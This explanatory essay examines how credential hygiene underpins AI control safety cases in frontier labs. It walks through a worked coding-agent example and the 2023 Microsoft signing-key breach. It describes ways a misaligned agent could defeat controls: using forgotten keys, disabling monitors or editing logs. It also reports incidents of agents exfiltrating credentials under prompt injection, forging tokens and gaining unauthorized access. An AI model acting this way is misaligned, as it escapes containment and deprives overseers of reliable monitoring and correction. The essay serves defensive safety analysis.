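# Credential hygiene in frontier AI labs as a precondition for AI control

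## AI control and what a credential does

AI control is the part of AI safety concerned with measures to prevent serious harm from an AI system even if it tries to get around them. These systems are mostly AI agents, models that act through tools (by writing and running code, for instance) instead of only answering questions. The companies that build the most advanced models, often called frontier labs, use such agents for their own engineering and research. They limit what the agents can access, watch what they do, and try to stop them if something goes wrong. These measures depend on credentials. A credential is anything a person or program presents to prove it may use a system, such as a password, key, token or certificate. If a lab argues that its agent is safe to use because it cannot get out of the environment where it works, a working key within the agent's reach could undermine that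 argument.

In the simplest case, an agent with a valid credential needs no hacking skill, because the system accepts the credential as it would from the rightful holder. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026 in which a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code, the company's coding agent, with a prompt that asked it to send out the cloud credentials on the employee's machine. Claude complied in 24 of 25 runs. Anthropic does not report what those credentials gave access to or how long they were valid. Claude was doing what its user appeared to want, so the result is not evidence that the model had aims of its own. But Anthropic concluded that only controls in the environment could have helped, either a block on outgoing traffic or a file boundary that kept the credentials away from the agent.

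### Control, alignment and ordinary security

Researchers at the nonprofit Redwood Research coined the term "AI control" in December 2023, according to *AI Control*, an explainer from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Redwood Research's *AI Control* defines a controlled AI as one that "is unable to cause damage even if it is egregiously misaligned", where "misaligned" means having goals that differ from what its developers intended. Redwood says a lab can evaluate this by measuring how capable a model is of subverting the controls, regardless of its inclination to try. A forgotten key therefore counts against a lab even if no agent has ever used it, because it adds to what a hostile model could do.

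Alignment seeks to ensure that agents do not attempt harmful things, while control seeks to ensure that they do not succeed (CSET). *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (Phuong, Jenner and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind's plan for its own agents, treats control as a second layer of defence in case alignment fails. It assumes a worst case in which all copies of a model that the lab cannot vouch for share one hostile goal and cooperate in pursuing it. Phuong, Jenner and colleagues do not expect real models to behave that badly, and they described the models of July 2026 as neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned. Control is a tool for models around human level or moderately above, and they expect it to become infeasible against vastly superintelligent systems.

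Control also differs from the security that protects a company against the public, a distinction Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research draws in *Comparing risk from internally deployed AI*. A Facebook user can type anything into a post but should still be unable to open a stranger's private messages. Fixed, automated rules enforce this without anyone at the company having to watch. Facebook's engineers, however, need wide access to do their jobs, so companies rely on people to check their work. A colleague reviews the code, or several engineers approve a sensitive command. How a lab should hand out credentials depends a good deal on whether an AI agent should be treated like a user or like an engineer.

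### What a credential proves

When a program requests something from another system, that system has to check who is asking and decide whether to allow the request. Authentication is the identity check. The *Glossary* of NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as the process by which a claimant proves possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or cryptographic key, that is tied to a particular account. Authorization is the decision to grant access. A code repository might authenticate a job as "evaluation worker 12" and then authorize it to read files but not change them.

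Authentication shows that someone has "possession and control" of the right secret, but usually not how they got it, so a copied password still passes the password check. Further checks, such as on where a request comes from, can help.

NIST itself uses "credential" narrowly, for the record that binds an identity to an authenticator. NIST's *credential* entry, which collects definitions from several federal standards, also has a looser one, "evidence attesting to one's right to credit or authority". That is closer to how engineers talk. For them the word covers several quite different objects:

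- A password is a string of characters for a person to remember.
- An API key does a similar job for software, which sends the key along with each request to a service.
- A token is something a system typically issues after a successful login. It can carry a list of permitted actions and an expiry time.
- A signing key is a private cryptographic key with which a system signs data, so that others can check that the data is genuine.
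- A machine identity is one that a cloud provider attaches to a computer or a job. Programs running there can receive temporary credentials without anyone having stored a password.

A signing key needs particular care because anyone who obtains it can make new tokens for the service that uses it, including an administrator's. OpenAI's agents did this with the key of an internal software registry during the July 2026 incident, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Machine identities don't require a stored password, but an agent that runs code on the machine may be able to obtain whatever access the machine has.

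Credentials also differ in how long they last. A static credential stays valid until someone changes it by hand, while a short-lived credential expires automatically within minutes or hours. Another difference is reach, the set of systems a holder can open with a credential, either directly or through other credentials found along the way. For example, a key that opens only one storage folder gains a wider reach if someone saves an administrator's password in that folder.

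### One credential from issue to withdrawal

Credential hygiene is the routine work of issuing, storing, limiting, replacing, withdrawing and logging credentials. One such credential is a token that lets an agent download software packages from a lab's internal registry during a test run.

The first step is to issue the token, either one for each run or one for all of them. Many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same registry credential by design, according to its technical report on the July incident. Sharing saves effort, but the credential alone does not identify which workload is calling, and nobody can cut off one holder without cutting off the rest.

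Source code and shared folders are bad places to store the token, because anyone who can read them can copy it. A secrets manager is a service that stores credentials and releases them only to identities with permission. OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes such an arrangement, with key management services for the secrets and role-based rules about which people and workloads may retrieve them. After release, the token can still leak from the agent's working environment. Anthropic's desktop agent, Cowork, keeps the user's credentials in the host computer's keychain and out of the virtual machine where the agent's code runs, so they cannot leak from that machine. The agent could still misuse its legitimate access, so this protects the credentials better than it protects the systems they give access to.

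Least privilege is the rule that each identity gets only the access its task needs. Our token should allow only downloads from the registry, not uploads or changes to user accounts. CSET gives the example of an agent that is allowed to propose changes to a company's code but not to apply them permanently until a human has reviewed them. Access can also be limited in time. In OpenAI's 2024 design, access to sensitive resources expired unless someone renewed it, and access to stored model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) needed approval from more than one person. Those rules concerned researchers and developers, though, and a lab that is strict with its staff may still be lax with the credentials its automated jobs carry.

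Each time the agent uses the token, the registry checks it and should log the use. The log entry is most useful if it identifies a single holder and the agent cannot edit it. Even then, the log can fail to reveal an attack. Anthropic observes that once hostile text has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorized request.

Replacement, or rotation, means issuing a new token and invalidating the old one, either on a schedule or after a suspected compromise. This is easy if the token has one known user, but hard if copies have spread to places nobody remembers, because changing it may break something important. Withdrawal, or revocation, ends access altogether. Separate credentials help here too. The virtual machine in Cowork gets its own token for each session, with reduced permissions, and Anthropic can revoke that token without affecting the user's.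 OpenAI's *Supplier Security Measures* require suppliers to have procedures for reporting and revoking compromised credentials. They also require verifying a user's identity before issuing a reset or a temporary credential, since revocation achieves nothing if the replacement goes to an impostor.

### Inside a lab's research infrastructure

A lab's agents work inside a large infrastructure. OpenAI's job posting *Principal Software Engineer Infrastructure Security* lists GPU supercomputing clusters, services from several cloud providers, access brokers and key management platforms among its parts. A cluster is a pool of machines that software manages together. OpenAI uses Kubernetes for this. Kubernetes controls where jobs run and what they may do, so an administrator's credential for it is one of the lab's more valuable assets.

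Agents do much of their work in sandboxes, which are restricted computing environments meant to keep what runs inside them away from other systems. According to OpenAI's technical report, before July 2026 each training or evaluation run had its own container, a lightweight form of sandbox, with ordinary programming tools. The lab controlled the container's network connections separately, with restrictions that varied by task.

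Programmers rely on other people's software, which complicates isolation. Rather than let every container download packages from the public internet, OpenAI ran an internal package registry, a product called Artifactory, from which containers could fetch what they needed. Some workloads could also read web pages through a central cache. These arrangements were sensible and reduced direct exposure. But Artifactory used its own internet access to fetch packages, so a container with no internet connection could still reach a service that had one. The container's isolation therefore depended on what the registry allowed anyone holding its credential to do.

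Monitoring supplements these measures. It includes conventional records of logins and network traffic, as well as checks of the model's chain of thought, the working text a model produces before it acts. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires the company's expanded monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluation runs that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that this monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running the model) being monitored. The document lists monitoring, alignment and security measures as three separate safeguards, but they are not fully separate, because monitors, log stores and shutdown tools are programs that also have credentials. The case for control rests on five premises about infrastructure, one of which is that an agent cannot obtain those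 credentials.

### Agents as insiders

Shlegeris guesses, though he is unsure, that agents doing an engineer's job will need something like an engineer's access. He reports that security staff at AI companies often imagine agents confined to a small, carefully locked interface, as Facebook's users are. Several commenters on the post disagreed with his prediction. They pointed out that software companies do not give every developer full control of the live servers, even though work would go faster if they did, and that agents could likewise be split into narrow roles. So far the trend favours Shlegeris on how broad the access will be. Anthropic says that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, an idea it would have rejected out of hand twelve months earlier. Labs can still split agents into narrow roles, but the separation will only be as good as the separate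 credentials that enforce it.

The insider comparison fits official definitions quite well. US government guidance describes an insider threat as someone using authorized access, "wittingly or unwittingly", to do harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI models now meet both parts of this definition, because they have the access and can take damaging actions that nobody intended. Most existing government programmes cover only persons, which leaves a gap. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025) replaces "person" with "entity" in the definition, which makes the gap look simple to close.

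Labs have not solved the human version of the insider problem. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers concede that they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call the two risks "functionally indistinguishable", which seems too strong. The most important difference is how many insiders or agents could be hostile at once. Phuong and colleagues put malicious insiders at under 0.1% of human employees, whereas close to all of a lab's internal agents could be hostile if they run on the same misaligned model. Approval by a second person works because that person is probably honest, but approval by a second copy of the same model offers much less assurance. Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* also lists this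 difference first. Even if a lab divides permissions among a thousand agents, it could in the worst case still face a single adversary who holds them all.

A token that expires after an hour leaves a human thief little time, but an agent, or many agents at once, can do a lot in an hour. Employees who abuse a password risk their jobs and possibly prosecution, and companies have relied on that deterrent where technical barriers were weak. An agent has no job to lose and no legal accountability, so a key that was reasonably safe in a folder open to all staff may not be safe once agents can read the folder.

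Some differences between AI agents and human staff help the defender. A lab can read an agent's reasoning, erase its memory, replay an incident or shut the agent down, and agents have no time away from work to plan in private. Staff would not tolerate having to request a fresh, narrow permission for every small task, but an agent can do so all day, which makes strict least privilege more practical for agents than for people.

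Labs may not keep their AI agents separate from one another. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* describes pressure to let agents share machines or even user accounts, because separation wastes computing power. In the essay's more optimistic case, agents submit jobs to the cluster with roughly the permissions of a machine learning researcher. In the pessimistic case, they also rewrite the job scheduler and the operating system, including some of the code that enforces permissions.

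There is also no agreement yet on whose identity an agent should act under. Anthropic leaves open whether an agent should have its own identity or act as an extension of its user and inherit the user's permissions. NIST is still inviting comments on a draft concept paper about the subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). An agent that borrows an employee's credentials can do everything the employee can do, however small its task, and the logs will show the employee's name.

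## What a control safety case assumes about infrastructure

A lab that relies on control needs to show that its measures would hold up against an agent working to defeat them. One way is to write a control safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given AI deployment is safe because of its control measures. Much of the evidence comes from testing a model against those measures. But the argument also depends on facts about accounts, keys and machines, which a lab can get wrong even if it tests the model well.

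### The six steps of a safety case

Safety cases are much older than AI safety. The UK nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and other industries with dangerous products followed. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, adapted the method to advanced AI. Their version aims to show that the probability of a catastrophe, in one particular setting and over a fixed period, is below an acceptable threshold such as 0.1%. Developers can argue that their systems are incapable of causing a catastrophe anywhere, that control measures would stop them, that they would not try, or that credible AI advisers vouch for them. Whichever argument they choose, they work through six steps:

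1. Define what they want to deploy and where. This covers the models, the other software and the people involved.
2. Specify the unacceptable outcomes, turning "no catastrophe" into concrete claims such as "the model weights will stay on the lab's servers".
3. Justify the deployment assumptions, meaning the claims about the setting on which the rest of the argument depends.
4. Divide the whole into subsystems small enough to analyse, for instance one agent and the model that monitors it.
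5. Assess the risk that a subsystem causes an unacceptable outcome on its own.
6. Assess the risk that subsystems cause one by interacting.

Clymer and colleagues limit the deployment assumptions to claims that do not depend on how the AI systems behave. Their main example is that human outsiders will not steal the weights without meaningful help from an AI. This depends on the outsiders' abilities and the developer's security, and Clymer and colleagues suggest that third-party auditors test it by attacking the developer's defences. Their framework also requires secure weights for any control argument, because a human thief could run the model without the controls.

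Credentials fall under more than one part of this scheme. Whether someone has left an administrator's key in a shared folder is a deployment assumption, because it doesn't depend on the agent's behaviour. Whether the agent would find and use the key is a question about a subsystem, and also about interactions if two supposedly separate agents can both read the folder. A developer could check its defences against thieves and test the agent in a sandbox without ever checking the folder for keys.

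An unchecked assumption can matter more than the quality of the tests. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers may attach probabilities to their claims and combine them with a standard rule:

P(A and B) = P(A given B) × P(B)

Suppose tests show that a deployment is 99.9% likely to be safe if the assumptions hold, and the developer is 90% confident that they do. The argument then supports only about 90% confidence that the deployment is safe (0.999 × 0.9), and even perfect tests would barely raise that. If the assumptions fail, catastrophe isn't certain, since an agent may do nothing with a key it could take, but the developer would need a separate argument about that case.

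Labs now publish arguments of roughly this form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims. Several are about the models, for example that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the company would probably mitigate the harm if a model turned out to be misaligned, and here the report describes monitoring, sandboxing, code review and the security of the weights. The argument is partly about alignment and partly about control, and the control part depends on the infrastructure working as described.

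### The 2025 sketch

Korbak, Clymer and colleagues, in *A sketch of an AI control safety case*, worked out in 2025 what a case based on control alone might look like. They imagined an agent that an AI company uses internally, and argued that it would not exfiltrate sensitive information, meaning send it out of the company. The evidence comes from a control evaluation. A red team, people who play the attacker, deliberately builds models that try to exfiltrate data in a stand-in for the real environment. The safety case then depends on three claims:

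- The red team adequately elicited the models' ability to exfiltrate data. Otherwise a low success rate might only mean that the attackers did a poor job.
- The control measures remain at least as effective in deployment as they were in the test.
- Developers extrapolate conservatively from the models' performance when they predict the probability of exfiltration in deployment.

Most of a control safety case's assumptions about infrastructure fall under its claim about effectiveness in deployment. This claim assumes that the monitor still receives every action, that the network rules are the same as in testing, and that the real machine holds nothing useful to an attacker that the test machine did not.

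Redwood Research's *Takeaways from sketching a control safety case* acknowledges that making such a case depends heavily on judgment. Its author used to think of a control evaluation as a "magical box" that takes in a red team and some computing power and produces a reliable bound on risk. Trying to write a safety case changed the author's mind, because assumptions enter at every step and decisive experiments cannot settle all of them.

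Control researchers try to make pessimistic assumptions. Redwood Research's *Thoughts on the conservative assumptions in AI control* lists several, including that the AIs are always trying to subvert the safety measures, that they can plan this without leaving readable traces, that all copies can follow one coordinated strategy, and that they know exactly which measures are in use. These assumptions are about the model. An equally pessimistic assumption about the infrastructure would be that somebody has left a working key where the agent can read it.

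### Five premises about infrastructure

A formula from Clymer and colleagues helps to show where infrastructure enters the argument. They consider a developer with a strict policy of withdrawing all its AI systems, pending a new review, as soon as it catches one making a competent attempt at catastrophe. If each attempt is independent of the others, the probability that an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one is:

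P(succeeds) / [P(caught) + P(succeeds)]

The formula is useful even though, as Clymer and colleagues point out, attempts are not really independent, because an agent that fails unnoticed may learn something about the controls. The probability of success depends on which systems the agent can open. The probability of catching the agent depends on monitors and logs it has not tampered with, and on records that identify it. Developers have to estimate both probabilities in a test environment. The formula also assumes that catching the agent ends its access.

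This suggests five premises. The list is my interpretation of what the arguments in the works discussed here depend on. Several authors discuss individual premises, but none of these works sets out all five. Whether control strictly requires all of them is a separate question.

- Containment: the agent can reach only the systems it was granted.
- Attribution: each action can be traced to the agent or person who took it.
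- Independence: monitors, logs and shutdown tools run on credentials that the agent cannot obtain.
- Revocation: access can be withdrawn before it does serious damage.
- Fidelity: the environment in which control was tested matches the one in which the agent is used.

The safety case needs the containment premise because a red team can only measure attacks on systems it knows the agent can reach. Clymer and colleagues describe a control argument based on isolation, in which a sandboxed agent interacts with the world only through a few well-monitored channels. A working credential for another system can give the agent an extra, unmonitored channel. For example, if a lab lets an agent read a code repository, and years ago someone pasted the password for a deployment server into one of its scripts, the lab has unintentionally given the agent access to the server too.

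Containment is often much weaker than a control safety case assumes. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two systems that let agents run arbitrary code with excessive privileges, unrestricted access to files and outgoing network connections. Telling the agent to leave certain files alone would not fix this. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026), which covers agents that operate research instruments, notes that instructions cannot serve as a boundary because a model may misread or misapply them. It recommends keeping credentials, where possible, inside the tool or service that needs them. It also recommends treating a sandbox's settings as security-relevant code, since the software provides a means of isolation but leaves the policy to whoever configures it. NVIDIA's agent runtime OpenShell gives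 the agent placeholders instead of real credentials. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent that tries to send a credential to an unapproved destination then sends only the placeholder.

Attribution matters most after an alert. The lab has to know which agent to stop, what else that agent did, and whether others are doing the same. It also has to know whether an agent was responsible at all, or its measured rates of agent misbehaviour will be wrong. The assumption that actions can be attributed fails if ten agents and a nightly maintenance script share one service account, however complete the log is. *Law at the Speed of AI* summarises work by Chan and colleagues, who count attributing actions to particular agents and their users as one of three basic functions of agent infrastructure. A control argument may need finer detail, such as which version of the model took the action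 and what prompt it was responding to.

The evidence in a control safety case depends on the independence premise. A week without alerts is reassuring only if the agent could not have disabled the monitor. Suppose a lab runs its agents and its monitoring service on the same cluster, with one administrator credential for both. An agent that obtains the credential can switch off the monitor or edit the logs. Reading the monitor's settings would weaken the safety case less, because Redwood's pessimistic assumptions already grant that the agent knows which measures are in use, though not that it can change them. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) also lists attacks on the assurance infrastructure as a possible route to harm. The premise can fail without an attack too. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches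 to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) found that variations in routine work can gradually erode the independence of safeguards.

For revocation, what counts is timing:

time to detect + time to decide + time to withdraw access < time to serious damage

An automatic alert shortens the time it takes to detect misuse of a credential, but not the time it takes to replace the credential. A lab might spot misuse of a static key within a minute and then spend a day finding out which production jobs would break if it changed the key. Short-lived credentials avoid that delay, provided they expire before the damage is done. The time available to respond also depends on the type of damage, and Anthropic's report makes separate claims about reversible and irreversible threats. A lab can restore deleted files from a backup, so it has some time to react, but it cannot undo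 the theft of model weights.

A control safety case relies on the fidelity premise, that the test environment matches the real one, to apply test results to actual use. The premise is never literally true. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) acknowledges that test conditions "will never perfectly match" those of actual use. The safety case needs only that the two environments do not differ in any way that would help the agent or hinder the controls. Saved credentials are an obvious way for them to differ, because test containers often start out clean, while a real workspace accumulates configuration files and half-forgotten logins over months.

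The same OpenAI document describes how the company gave staff limited, monitored access to a long-running model, which misbehaved in ways that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and replayed a small set of the earlier tasks with stronger safeguards. The stronger safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. But the replay also differed from real use, because OpenAI could reconstruct the original environments only imperfectly.

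Sometimes a lab is wrong about the test environment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. A misconfiguration in a third party's test environment had given the models internet access. When Anthropic reviewed its own sandboxes, it also found misconfigurations that models had used, though none of these led to a compromise of outside systems. Such misconfigurations are a problem for a safety case because reviewers have to rely on an inaccurate description of the test.

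### A coding agent on an engineer's machine

Suppose a lab wants to use a coding agent internally. For each test run, it creates a new container with a copy of one repository and one token that expires after an hour and lets the agent read the code and propose changes. A monitor outside the container sees every command. The red team builds a version of the model that tries to send confidential code out of the company, and runs it 1,000 times. The model succeeds in 5 runs, the monitor catches it in 495, and the other 500 attempts fail without raising an alert. By the formula above, the chance that the agent succeeds before the monitor catches it is 0.005 / (0.495 + 0.005), or 1%. The lab decides that this risk is acceptable for this code.

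An engineer then starts the agent on a workstation that has the tools the agent needs. The agent runs under the engineer's account. The machine also holds a static cloud key, saved during an old project, which gives access to a storage area full of training data. The model and the monitoring software are the same as in the test.

| Premise | In the test | On the workstation |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | The token opens one repository | Fails: the saved key also opens the training data |
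| Attribution | Each run has its own token | Fails: actions with the saved key appear under the engineer's name |
| Independence | The container holds no credentials for the monitor or logs | Uncertain: fails if the engineer's account can change either |
| Revocation | Cancelling the token ends all access | Fails: the cloud key still works after the token is gone |
| Fidelity | The result describes this environment | Fails: the test machine held no saved keys |

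The 1% figure is still valid for the container, but it doesn't carry over to the workstation, where the agent has a route that did not exist in any of the 1,000 runs. If the red team repeated the test on the workstation, it might succeed in 100 runs while the monitor caught it in 300, for a risk of 25%. Those numbers are made up, and the lab can't know the real ones without another test.

None of the three claims in the 2025 sketch justifies relying on the result. The control measures are less effective than before. The red team may have elicited everything the model can do in an empty container, but it learned nothing about what the model can do with a cloud key. Conservative extrapolation doesn't help much either. The lab could triple its estimate to 3%, but that margin is meant to cover error in measuring the known routes, and there is no reason to expect it to cover a new one.

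The lab could fix this by requiring engineers to run the agent in the container, or by repeating the test on a copy of a typical workstation with dummy keys in place of the real ones. Either would be fairly easy, but someone first has to notice that the engineer's choice, which looks like a matter of convenience, has invalidated a safety argument.

### Control debt

*Notes on the gap*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, imagines a lab in 2027 that begins to suspect its model of scheming. The control team has well-tested measures ready, but when it looks at the production systems, it finds that the agents share long-lived credentials for the code repositories, because issuing one for each task had slowed engineers down. The logs include some commands but not what the tools returned, and some older systems delete their logs after a week. An AI agent rewrote part of the logging system in the previous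 quarter. The emergency plan is to post in the safety channel, and it isn't clear who has the authority to stop anything.

Each decision was reasonable when someone made it. The essay calls the accumulated result a debt, which the lab has to deal with when it needs a safety case. Some of it cannot be fixed later. For example, if a lab did not record an agent's actions six months ago, it cannot run a better monitor over them now. Shared keys are somewhat easier to fix, since a lab can replace them at any time. But by the time it does, engineers will have built their working habits around them, and a safety team that wants to remove them will have to argue with everyone whose work would slow down.

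The essay also explains why an ordinary security review might miss these problems. In its example, a memory shared by several agents could be encrypted, restricted and audited, and pass the review easily, but still undermine a safety estimate from tests in which the agents could not communicate. A competent security reviewer would probably object to a shared credential, however, so in that case good security practice and control call for the same thing.

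The 2027 lab is fictional, and the essay has only indirect evidence that real labs resemble it. The evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several specific vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched. The practical proposals apply however bad real labs' infrastructure is. Researchers who publish a control result should state the deployment assumptions behind it, such as how complete the logs are and how precisely they identify who did what. Benchmarks should include versions with partial logs and overly broad permissions, to measure how quickly a result deteriorates. A lab could also check whether a serious set of control measures would run on its own systems tomorrow, and list any obstacles.

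Labs can fix some of their accumulated security weaknesses if they are willing to stop work to do it. In 2026 OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it hardened its research environments, had red teams attack them, and extended its monitoring.

### The critique from safety engineering

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work in the field that AI researchers borrowed safety cases from, and they think AI safety cases leave out much of the original method. In established industries, a safety case starts when development starts and continues until the system goes out of service. Engineers identify hazards early, change the design to remove or reduce them, and keep a log of those that remain. In their reading, AI safety cases mostly try to justify a finished system at deployment. They contrast this with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because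 of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not just because it didn't crash in testing. Without safety work during development, they warn, a safety case can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

This criticism applies especially to credentials, which change much faster than a model does. A lab could truthfully certify on the day of deployment that no agent can read an employee's keys, and the statement could be false by the end of the week. Clymer and colleagues recommend that auditors monitor continuously and revoke a certification once new evidence invalidates the safety case. That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't address earlier design decisions, such as whether to give every agent its own identity, that determine how hard the assumptions will be to maintain.

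An outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case found a similar weakness. The case argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming. Six reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. They report in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) that the published case contained no model of the system or its environment. They could not tell whether the argument covered only the language model or also its tools and memory. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees and is responsible for Android and Gmail.

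The reviewers also disputed the premise that an AI would need the stealth of a top human expert to do severe harm. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Neither incident involved stealth. The reviewers argue that the damage came from access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls. DeepMind's argument concerned inability, but the reviewers' point also applies to control because credentials often give access to such pathways.

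Defenders of safety cases can reply that finding these problems is what a safety case is for. The critics largely agree. Feakins and colleagues write that building the argument should help the people building it notice gaps in their work. The reviewers of DeepMind's case praised it for being unusually explicit and said that its publication had made their analysis possible. A lab that never writes down its argument has the same hidden assumptions, but outsiders can't point them out.

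The reply is partly convincing, but it depends on how specific the written assumptions are. If the only assumption is that the agent "runs in a secure environment", a reviewer has nothing to check. If the assumption is that no machine running the agent holds an employee's saved keys, the reviewer can ask for a search of those machines, and for another one next month.

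## Passwords and keys that stay valid too long

Even a careful search of a lab's machines will probably miss some saved keys. The harm depends largely on whether those keys still work. A forgotten copy of a short-lived credential is usually useless by the time anyone finds it, but a copy of a static credential left over from an old project gives the same access as the original. This matters for the revocation premise because expiry withdraws access even if nobody has noticed a problem.

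### Lifetime, scope and secrecy

A credential's lifetime is how long it works, its scope is what it permits, and its secrecy depends on who else has a copy. These are easy to confuse because breaches often involve all three, but a lab can fix one without changing the others. For example, an administrator's token that expires in ten minutes still gives its holder administrator access until then.

Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched about 10 million websites for exposed credentials and asked the owners how the credentials had got there. One company had deliberately published a static Amazon cloud key. The key only allowed its holder to add records to one data stream, so the company expected nothing worse than junk data and higher bills. That may be reasonable if the key's scope really is that narrow, but several other owners who called their keys safe to publish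 were wrong about what the keys permitted.

### Why old keys survive

Engineers know they should replace old keys, but they are often afraid of breaking something. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) gives the risk of outages as the reason teams leave leaked secrets in place. GitGuardian sells tools for finding leaked secrets, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious, but a finding by Demir and colleagues fits its explanation. Owners of the most popular websites revoked exposed keys less often than owners of moderately popular ones. The researchers suggest that big sites use the same key in more places, which makes it harder to replace.

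It is also often unclear who is responsible for rotating a key. One website owner told Demir and colleagues that a former developer had exposed the credentials, and that the current site was built from a copy of the old code. Other companies had stopped using a service and left its key behind. Nobody is likely to rotate a key left by a departed colleague or an abandoned project. GitGuardian blames the problem on a lack of governance more than on a failure to detect leaks.

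While a credential remains valid, copies of it can accumulate. *Your Space is My Zone* (2026), a study of applications on AI model hubs, describes credentials in source code, container images and program logs. Build tools, which package a website's code for release, can automatically copy private settings, including keys, into files that every visitor's browser downloads. This can happen even when the developer has kept the key out of the source code, as the guidelines recommend, so a scan of that code would find nothing.

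GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories, against 5.6% of public ones. A lab's coding agents can read its internal repositories, which companies may be less careful with because outsiders can't read them. Agents can also find secrets on the machines they work on. GitGuardian analysed computers compromised in a 2025 attack on software developers and found that 44% held more than ten secrets. Most of the computers were shared machines for building and testing software, not personal workstations.

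### The arithmetic of exposure

If someone copies a key at a random moment in its lifetime, on average half of that lifetime remains. A thief can therefore use a key that is replaced every 90 days for an average of 45 days, and a one-hour token for an average of 30 minutes. A stolen static credential works until someone notices and replaces it.

Intrusions can go undetected for months. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), from Google's incident-response firm, gives a median of 14 days between an intruder's arrival and detection in 2025, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who take jobs under false pretences, the median was 122 days. The IT workers may be the better comparison for AI agents, because their employers gave them access. In 57% of the 2024 cases in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025), the organisation first learned of the intrusion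 from someone outside, sometimes through a ransom note.

An owner may discover a theft before the key expires, so the two limits work together. If the key's lifetime is L and the owner revokes it a time D after the theft, the average usable time is:

L/2 if D is at least L, and D − D²/(2L) if D is shorter than L

The table applies this formula, using Mandiant's medians as rough values for D. The medians measure how long intruders went undetected, which is not quite the same as how long a stolen key worked.

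| Credential | Theft never noticed | Revoked after 14 days | Revoked after 122 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Key replaced every 30 days | 15 days | 10.7 days | 15 days |
| Key replaced every 90 days | 45 days | 12.9 days | 45 days |
| Static key | No limit | 14 days | 122 days |

Replacing keys every 90 days shortens a thief's access by only about one day if the owner would have revoked the stolen key after two weeks anyway. It helps much more when nobody notices the theft for months. The one-hour token is far better in every column.

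Even 30 minutes may be more than an attacker needs, judging by Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The attacker can also be an AI agent, as in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorized access to several service credentials in that intrusion. Assuming that a token is stolen at a random moment also understates the risk, because an agent that chooses when to copy a token can take it just after the system issues it and have the full hour to use it.

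### Microsoft's 2016 signing key

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into email accounts at 22 organisations and more than 500 related personal accounts. The victims included the US commerce secretary and ambassador to China. The intruders had a Microsoft signing key that let them make their own login tokens.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains why the key still worked. The Board was a US government panel that investigated major cyber incidents. Microsoft had issued the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced such keys by hand, infrequently, and stopped altogether in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process. Microsoft had automated the process for business accounts and planned to do the same for consumer accounts,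 but had not yet done so. It also had no automatic alerts to the responsible teams about the age of active keys.

Microsoft had reason to pause manual key rotation, which had just caused an outage, but it was a mistake to leave the old keys valid during the pause with no replacement process or deadline. The Board concluded that the key would not have worked in 2023 if Microsoft had kept rotating keys by hand, finished automating the process, or set up alerts for ageing keys.

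Besides the key's long lifetime, a flaw in how Microsoft checked tokens contributed to the intrusion. The key should have opened only consumer accounts, but the flaw let the intruders use it on business accounts too. According to the Board, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other business customer without that flaw. Together, the key and the flaw gave access to essentially any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service.

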